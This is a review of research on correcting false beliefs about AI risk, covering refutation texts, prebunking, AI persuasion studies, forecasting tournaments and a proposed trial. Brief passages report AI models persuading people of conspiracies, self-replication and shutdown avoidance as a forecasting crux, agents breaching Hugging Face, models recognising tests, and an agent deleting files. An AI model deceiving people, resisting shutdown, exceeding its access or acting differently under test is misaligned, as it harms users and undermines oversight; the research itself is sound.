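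California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025, prohibits developers of the most advanced AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. Large developers that break the law face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A court can apply the law without deciding whether superintelligence is possible, because it can compare what a company said about its own tests with the results.

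The law exempts a developer's statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest forecast that proves wrong should be exempt. It does not cover lobbyists, commentators or political groups. A general ban on false statements about AI would be very hard to defend in an American court because the Constitution protects free speech, and it would give officials power over disputes that nobody can yet settle.

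### Detailed refutation

A detailed refutation states the false claim, says that it is false, explains why, and gives the correct account with its evidence. Teachers use such texts to correct misconceptions in science. Noah Schroeder and Aaron Kucera combined 44 comparisons in *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (2022) and found that students who read a refutation did about 0.4 standard deviations better than those who read an ordinary text.

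In *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021), Porter and Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. On average, a fact-check reduced false belief by 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* cites evidence that some of the benefit can last up to two years, but it recommends repeating corrections because people forget them.

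The main drawback of a refutation is that it requires attention. Baum thinks the method suits researchers and other committed readers better than people who hear a passing comment on television. It should also suit legislative staff, whose job is to read such documents.

### Inoculation

Inoculation, or prebunking, gives people a warning that somebody may try to mislead them and a short refutation of the false claim before they encounter it. A message to new congressional staff might read, "You may hear that this bill would jail developers for honest mistakes. It would not, because perjury requires a deliberate lie." Other versions teach people to recognise a misleading technique, such as quoting a rise in reports as if it were a rise in incidents. Some ask people to produce the counterarguments themselves, often in a game.

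A meta-analysis of 42 studies by Chang Lu and colleagues (2023), *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, found that inoculated people rated misinformation as about 0.36 standard deviations less credible. Effects in ordinary life are probably smaller. When Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues showed short inoculation videos as adverts on YouTube, viewers' ability to recognise a manipulative technique rose by about 5% within a day. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* reports that the effect of inoculation usually lasts at least a week, or three months or more with brief reminders, and that some versions may make people slightly more suspicious of true news.

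Baum cites research finding that inoculation works better than telling people the correct information. It is less clear whether it works better than correcting them afterwards. Walter and Murphy found an effect of .38 for rebuttals and .16 for forewarnings, though a forewarning need not include the refutation that full inoculation does. Nadia Brashier and colleagues tested the timing in *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (2021) by showing 2,683 people true and false headlines, with the labels "true" and "false" appearing before, during or after each headline. A week later, labels after the headline had reduced people's mistakes by 25%, compared with 9% for labels during it and 6% for labels before it.

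These labels were much simpler than an inoculation, and a review of research on conspiracy theories found that prebunking had larger effects than debunking. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that prebunking works better than debunking. Inoculation makes most sense when someone can predict the false claim and reach the audience first, as a committee's staff could before a hearing.

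### Consensus messages and affirmation

Consensus messages, which report the share of experts who agree, are meant to work in two steps. People who learn that nearly all climate scientists accept human-caused warming should raise their estimate of the agreement, and the higher estimate should then change their beliefs about the climate. The first step works much better than the second. Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues, in *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (2022), combined 43 experiments and found an effect of 0.55 standard deviations on perceived consensus but only 0.12 on belief in the facts. Bojana Većkalov and colleagues tested a climate message on 10,527 people in 27 countries in 2024. The effects were 0.47 on perceived consensus and 0.06 on belief in climate change, and support for public action did not increase. They measured opinions right after the message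 and did not test how long the effects last.

Baum cited studies in which consensus messages increased both belief in climate science and support for policy, but larger tests suggest this was too optimistic. He acknowledged that there was little expert consensus about AI to report in 2018 and urged experts to work towards one, starting with the existence of AGI projects. Experts could easily agree that such projects exist. But a message implying that they agree on the probability of catastrophe would itself be misinformation.

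Baum also recommended affirming people's self-worth. In the usual exercise, a person chooses a value that matters to them, such as loyalty or creativity, and writes about a time when they lived up to it. They then read information that they might find threatening. In theory, people who feel secure have less need to reject the information. To adapt this to debates about AI, Baum suggested praising AI researchers' contributions before arguing that superintelligence is possible, or acknowledging that extreme risks deserve attention before arguing that the risk from superintelligence is small.

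Newer evidence has weakened the case for this exercise more than for any of Baum's other corrective methods. *Self-affirmation and identity-driven political behavior* (2022), by Benjamin Lyons and colleagues, reports that several research teams consistently found little effect, using different exercises and measuring factual beliefs, conspiracy beliefs and political attitudes. Opening with sincere praise may still keep a conversation friendly, which is a reason to do it even if it doesn't make the evidence more convincing.

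### Conversations with AI systems

Unlike a printed fact-check, a chatbot can give each person a detailed refutation of their own reasons for a belief. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, and to rate their belief from 0 to 100. The treatment group then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to argue against that evidence, while a control group discussed an unrelated subject with it.

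Belief fell by about 20% on average, so a typical person who started at 80 would have finished at about 64. Roughly a quarter of the believers ended below the midpoint of the scale. The effect had not detectably faded after two months, which is unusual for a correction. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged one misleading and none false.

Later work by the same group suggests that the facts presented matter more than whether people think they are talking to an AI. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 955 people and told some of them that they were talking to a human expert. The conversations worked about equally well either way. This is encouraging for human experts, although few have time to answer thousands of people individually.

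Conversations with AI models can also spread false beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o discuss conspiracy theories with 2,724 people who were unsure about them. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief when told to argue for a theory about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against one. The standard version produced similar results. A second, corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief, and instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to mislead people.

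*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. Models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with factual claims, but the training and instructions that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, though donations don't show whether the arguments for them were true. Together, the two studies suggest that whoever writes a model's instructions could mislead people more effectively than a skilled human could.

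For beliefs about AI risk there is also a conflict of interest, because a chatbot that corrects false claims about AI companies is usually made by one. Readers would have more reason to trust the chatbot if outsiders could see its instructions and check a sample of its answers, as the fact-checker did in 2024. A chatbot can also correct only people who choose to talk to it, whereas the participants in these experiments were paid to.

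### Correcting the claim that nobody is building AGI

Pinker's claim that there were no AGI projects suits a short correction because public records contradict it. The left-hand column below is a complete 91-word correction.

| Sentence | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. | Gives the fact that readers should remember, and defines the term so that nobody can argue about a different one |
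| OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both said that AGI is their goal, and a survey in 2017 found at least 45 active projects in 30 countries. | Supplies evidence that readers can check |
| The claim that nobody is trying to build AGI is false. | Repeats the error once, briefly, with a clear label |
| It may have seemed right in 2018 because most AI products then did only one kind of task. | Explains the mistake without insulting anyone who believed it |
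| Experts still disagree about whether these projects will succeed and how dangerous success would be. | Stops readers from taking the correction as proof of something larger |

The order of the sentences in a correction is probably not critical. In *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) compared formats in four experiments and found that the choice made little difference. The content matters more, because a correction that said only "the claim is false" would leave readers with nothing to replace the false belief.

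The explanation of the mistake is worded with "may" because it is a guess about why people believed the claim. A writer with no plausible explanation should leave this part out. "At least" is there because a later survey found more. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the error, so a retraction by Pinker would probably persuade more of his readers than the same words from Baum.

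### When the claim is an unsettled forecast

The same form of correction does not work for the forecast that AI will cause human extinction within ten years, or for the forecast that it never will. The correction would have to open with an established fact about the future, and no such fact exists. Labelling either forecast false would itself be a claim without enough evidence. If events later contradicted the correction, readers would also have reason to doubt the writer's other corrections.

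A writer can still correct errors around the forecast, such as a misquoted survey or an invented consensus. For the forecast itself, the accurate course is to describe the disagreement:

Experts disagree about how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. When AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024, the median estimate was 10%, though only about a tenth of those invited replied. In a 2022 study, forecasters with strong track records gave a median estimate of 0.38% for extinction by 2100. The two groups answered different questions, and there isn't enough evidence to tell which is closer to the truth. Much of the dispute is about how capable AI will become and whether people will be able to control it.

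This statement names the outcome, because "catastrophe" could mean anything from a large financial loss to extinction. It dates the figures and identifies whose they are, so readers know which "experts" are meant. It gives a high and a low estimate and notes that they answer different questions. The last sentence describes what readers can watch for to update their own view. The statement doesn't suggest that the truth lies halfway between the two figures, or that governments should wait until the experts agree, as the tobacco industry argued.

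Admitting uncertainty may reduce readers' trust in a writer, but perhaps not by much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) found that giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, and less than vague verbal warnings did. However, the study used figures with narrow ranges, such as unemployment. A much wider range, such as 0.38% to 10%, might make readers doubt that anyone knows much about the subject.

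A disputed forecast can become a factual error once its date passes. Until 2023, a fair writer could only report that others disagreed with Vernor Vinge's 1993 forecast of superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Since then, writers have been able to correct it, provided they say what would have counted as success.

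## Experiments on changing beliefs about AI risk

Until a forecast's date passes, nobody can check whether people who changed their minds about it became more accurate. An experimenter who corrects a false belief about President Obama's birthplace can count how many participants then answer correctly. But if a lecture raises someone's estimate of the risk of extinction from 5% to 20%, the experimenter learns only that the lecture was persuasive. A lecture that lowered the estimate from 20% to 5% would be just as persuasive, and at most one of these changes would make the estimate more accurate.

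### What researchers can score

A single probability may not capture what a person believes. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a six-sided die. You know that one side has a star and that three others might. The chance of rolling a star is therefore between 1/6 and 4/6. Two people with this knowledge could answer 17% and 67%, depending on how they understood the question. If they then learned that one of the doubtful sides was blank, the upper figure would fall to 50% and the lower one would stay the same, so a survey that recorded only the lower figure would not show that they had learned anything. CSET argues that AI risk is mostly like this, because ignorance matters more than chance.

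Even when a risk is unsettled, researchers can test participants' factual knowledge, such as whether they know if a chatbot looks up its answers. They can also check participants' estimates for contradictions, such as rating extinction by 2050 as more likely than extinction by 2100. To test whether participants understand an argument they reject, researchers can ask them to summarise it and have its supporters mark the summary.

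Short-term forecasts are the closest substitute for the real question. A common measure of their accuracy, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared forecasts of test results with the actual results. The median forecast was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. Some respondents explained their forecasts, and they had either not extrapolated the existing trend or expected companies to be reluctant to report high scores.

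Accuracy on short-term questions is only indirect evidence that someone's forecasts about catastrophe are accurate, because a person could predict next year's benchmark results well and still be badly wrong about 2100.

### Whether stories about extinction distract from present harms

In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial asking people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on risk assessment, quotes the editorial's view that "narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Lofgren's objection to SB 1047 was similar. Both objections rest on the claim that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harms AI already causes. An experiment can test part of that claim without settling how likely extinction is.

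*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The researchers recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, all American except 1,500 British participants in Study 2. Each participant in a treatment group read five headlines with their opening text, about either catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

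Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows the average change in ratings among people who read the existential-risk headlines.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
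| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they corrected for the number of tests. Afterwards, only the two increases in the top row and the +0.18 were clearly different from zero. The headlines therefore made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, with no consistent sign that they made people less worried about present harms.

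The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. Study 3 did not replicate it, and the published figures for that study imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely among its participants. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British. Study 2 also had participants rate one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas those in Study 3 rated them all. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, or the fall could have been due to chance. The title's "do not distract" is slightly stronger than the paper's conclusion that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically"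 come at the expense of attention to present ones.

The ratings also show how hard it is to measure concern. Participants thought present harms more likely than existential ones but gave both about the same score for impact. People probably give any serious harm a high score, and a ten-point scale leaves no room for anything worse, so the similar scores probably don't mean that participants considered human extinction about as significant as biased decisions or job losses. The capability question was also ambiguous, because participants had to judge how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after Study 1 and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

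Participants read five headlines once, so the experiments cannot show whether the effects last, or whether people who follow the news for a year eventually tire of warnings and ignore them all. The experiments also test only part of the critics' complaint. A participant can give both kinds of risk high ratings, but a newspaper has limited pages and a legislature has limited hearings. Discussion of extinction could take up those pages and hearings even if no reader became less worried about bias. The record of California's legislature during the debate over SB 1047 provides more direct evidence on that point than any survey.

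### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. He spoke for about 13 minutes and then discussed the argument for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard. Kestin raised objections he had collected beforehand, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

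*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey that audience members took before and after a public event. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded". About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed the survey both times.

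The mean estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but these are the midpoints of adjacent ranges, so it could not have risen by less. Most people (54 of the 89) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (percentage points) |
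|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Only one person had heard nothing about the arguments. Too few people described themselves as experts to show a trend, since their 20% is two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with the objections, which is possible but hard to infer from two answers.

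The audience was far from typical. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in YouGov's 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who choose to attend an evening talk with this title may be unusually open to its argument. Forty people who took the first survey did not complete the second, and some of them may have left because they disliked the talk.

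There was also no control group. Kestin and Soares calculate that the pattern of changes is 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move upwards than if they were equally likely to move either way. That makes chance a poor explanation, but it doesn't identify the cause. Some people may have given a higher number because they had just heard the speaker argue for one, or because they had thought about the question for an hour. Asking a randomly chosen half of the audience to answer again just before the talk would have shown how much answers change without the talk. A talk of the same length by a sceptic such as Cal Newport would have been a better comparison.

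Soares gave the talk, wrote the book it promoted and helped to write the study, so he had an interest in the result. The paper discloses his role and lists most of these limitations. It is less convincing where it treats rising confidence as evidence that people were updating their beliefs and gaining clarity. Self-rated confidence rose most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, among those who had known little, but a misleading talk could have had the same effect.

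Before the event, people's estimates were unrelated to how familiar they were with the arguments. Afterwards, those who had known least gave higher estimates than those who had known most. The survey can't show whether the talk moved newcomers too far, as someone who trusts the better-informed audience members could conclude, or brought them closer to the truth, as someone who trusts Soares could conclude.

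### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much longer debate, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They worked in teams and went through four stages, refining their forecasts and explaining their reasons to one another. The organisers offered money for accuracy and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

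No one could check forecasts about 2100 in time to reward accuracy, so the tournament used "reciprocal scoring" for distant questions. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and whoever predicted those answers best scored highest. This is a useful test of whether opponents know each other's views, but a much weaker test of who is right. If everyone shared the same error, the highest score would go to whoever predicted that error.

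The people with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of the risk. The median estimate of extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts, but 0.24% among the top fifth of scorers, a group of only five people. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the Institute, says superforecasters did better than experts mainly because they predicted other superforecasters better. Superforecasters are a small community and have often discussed forecasts with one another, so their advantage may have had little to do with insight into AI.

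Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months neither the superforecasters nor the AI experts had materially changed the other group's mind. The superforecasters' final median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, about an eighth of the AI experts' figure. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few minds changed even among the most active participants.

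Karger and colleagues think people were partly looking for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so when nobody could check the answer for decades. As evidence, they point out that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were. The overestimate suggests a bias, but the difference between near and distant forecasts is weaker evidence, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it far surpasses humans would also expect little harm at first.

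Participants who commented on the announcement gave more ordinary explanations. One said a single forecast took about 90 minutes, and that feedback often arrived more than a week later, when he had forgotten the details. He described his teammates as "mostly anonymous usernames". Another doubted that written comments were a good way to discuss anything so complicated, and wanted calls instead. A commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not have been typical.

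Disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains only a little of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070, and domain experts put it at 6%. Without that assumption, the same superforecasters had given 0.225% and the experts 2%. The experts' figure was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it, although the wording of the two questions differed slightly. Despite this disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks.

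### How the forecasts have done since

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests, and experts 24.6%. The largest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in which AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores, for which lower is better, were 0.95 and 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

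Across all 38 questions, however, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both overestimated progress in green technology. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Most importantly, people who did well on the short-term questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk than people who did badly. So far the scores give little reason to trust one side more than the other about 2100. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

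### Eight weeks of argument between 22 people

Participants may have reached a stalemate because they had too many subjects to cover and never really understood the argument about AI. The Institute therefore ran a smaller project on AI alone in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in 2024, describes the project, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

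The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts. The organisers found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common. Over eight weeks, both groups read, wrote and held video calls. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

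| Median estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The gap shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Debate was not the only cause. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from officials and the public after the release of GPT-4.

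Participants could summarise their opponents' arguments accurately, both during the project and in later surveys, so ignorance of the other side's case does not explain the result very well. This counts against the idea, raised in Field's survey of AI experts, that scepticism comes mainly from unfamiliarity with safety research. Unfamiliarity may still explain the views of people who have not spent 80 hours on the subject.

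The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would soon be answered and whose answers would change people's minds about the long-term risk. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how much a fairly informative crux would matter. Suppose a concerned participant gives catastrophe a 25% chance and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. The event could change her mind a lot, but the average of the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is still 25% (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%). If she expected her estimate to rise or fall on average, she should already have adjusted it.

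One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%. Sceptics cared more about demonstrations of this kind than about theoretical arguments. The 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the kind of real event that sceptics said could change their minds, though the agents did not demonstrate all those abilities. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether the breach changed their views.

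Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median sceptic gave 2450 as the year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping events, and the median concerned participant gave 2045. The groups were fairly close when asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including very low well-being. Sceptics put the chance at 30% and concerned participants at 40%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* calls this substantial evidence that disagreement shrinks over longer periods and with broader definitions of harm. But the question changed both the period and the definition, so the answers don't show how much each contributed.

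The two groups' forecasts rested on different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned participants reasoned from the extinction of many large animals when humans arrived, and expected a more intelligent AI to be similarly dangerous to us. No benchmark result by 2030 is likely to settle which starting point is better. People in both groups also said they would change their view substantially if their peers did, perhaps because they would assume their peers had learned something. A correction might therefore work best when it first convinces a few people whom the rest of a group trusts.

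The project was too small and unusual to show that debate never works. Its organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, and they may be harder to persuade than undecided people. Such stubbornness is also common in other subjects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% called it complicated. Some in the last group said they had learned when each theory held.

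### Messages that mobilise people

Campaigners usually want people to act, and a message can prompt action without making people better informed. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, written with the Seismic Foundation and the campaign agency Blue State, tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The study also used survey data from five countries to identify two types of people who might be especially receptive, "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians".

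The paper suggests that the response to extinction was weak because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't easily relate extinction to their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but ranking messages by their appeal does not test them. People may also think extinction is less likely than job losses, as Hoes and Gilardi's participants did, which would be a sensible reason to do less about it.

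A message test also can't show that people would act. Writing to a legislator takes more effort than telling a researcher that you might, and the paper's aim is *sustained* mobilisation, which would take months to measure. The results are more useful for choosing which messages to put through a proper trial.

Persuasion, mobilisation and correction can conflict. Suppose a campaign tells parents that chatbots will destroy most jobs by the time their children leave school. If the parents believe it and call their representative, the campaign has persuaded and mobilised them. But the effect of AI on jobs is unsettled, so a careful correction would make the parents less certain and possibly less active. The Centre's strategy is to use everyday concerns to build what it calls "policy demand" for measures against AI risks. This is honest if the messages are accurate, and many of the harms to children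 and workers are real. But success would be little evidence that the public understood AI any better, and voters might demand rules suited to different dangers from the ones the campaigners fear most.

### A trial of correction

None of these experiments corrected a specific false belief about AI, and none set out to study the developers and officials whose decisions matter most. A trial that did both would need a belief that documented evidence contradicts. For example, a third of the American adults in the Searchlight Institute's poll believed that programmers write down the rules a chatbot follows. A trial could try to correct that belief, but legislative staff may know better, so researchers should first survey them to find out which errors they make.

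If the error is common enough, the researchers could randomly assign legislative offices to two groups. They should assign whole offices because colleagues talk to each other. Staff in one group would read a short correction explaining how training works and why developers cannot simply delete a harmful rule. Staff in the other group would read an equally long text about AI that did not cover these points, and would get the correction after the trial.

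Researchers could ask participants about the belief immediately after the correction and again two months later to see whether the correction worked and lasted. They could also test whether it affected decisions by describing a company whose AI agent had deleted a customer's files. The company says it has "removed the rule responsible" and wants to put the agent back into service the next day. Participants would decide whether to ask for new tests first. Staff who understood the correction should be more suspicious of the company's claim. The survey could also ask for an estimate of extinction risk, but the researchers should not count a change in either direction as success.

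Recruitment would limit the effects such a trial could detect. Schiff and Schiff emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices. If one person from 10% of that many offices took part, each group would have about 365 people. That would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 33% to about 24% in the share of people who hold the false belief. Having the same chance of detecting a fall to 28% would require more than 1,300 people in each group. If people dropped out before the second survey, small effects would be even harder to detect.

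Developers would need a different question, since they know that nobody writes a chatbot's rules by hand. Some may believe that current models cannot recognise when someone is testing them, but OpenAI's safety reports contradict this. The researchers could show the evidence from those reports to half of a group of developers, then ask the whole group how much testing a hypothetical model should undergo before release. It would be better still to compare the test plans the two halves later write for real models, if a company would allow it.

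The trial could also vary who delivers the correction, such as a chatbot or a scientist on a committee's staff. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that the supposed messenger made little difference, but those conversations were not about the chatbot maker's own business. To avoid suspicion about the trial, sceptics and people worried about AI could agree on the wording of the correction, the questions and the measure of success before anyone saw the results.
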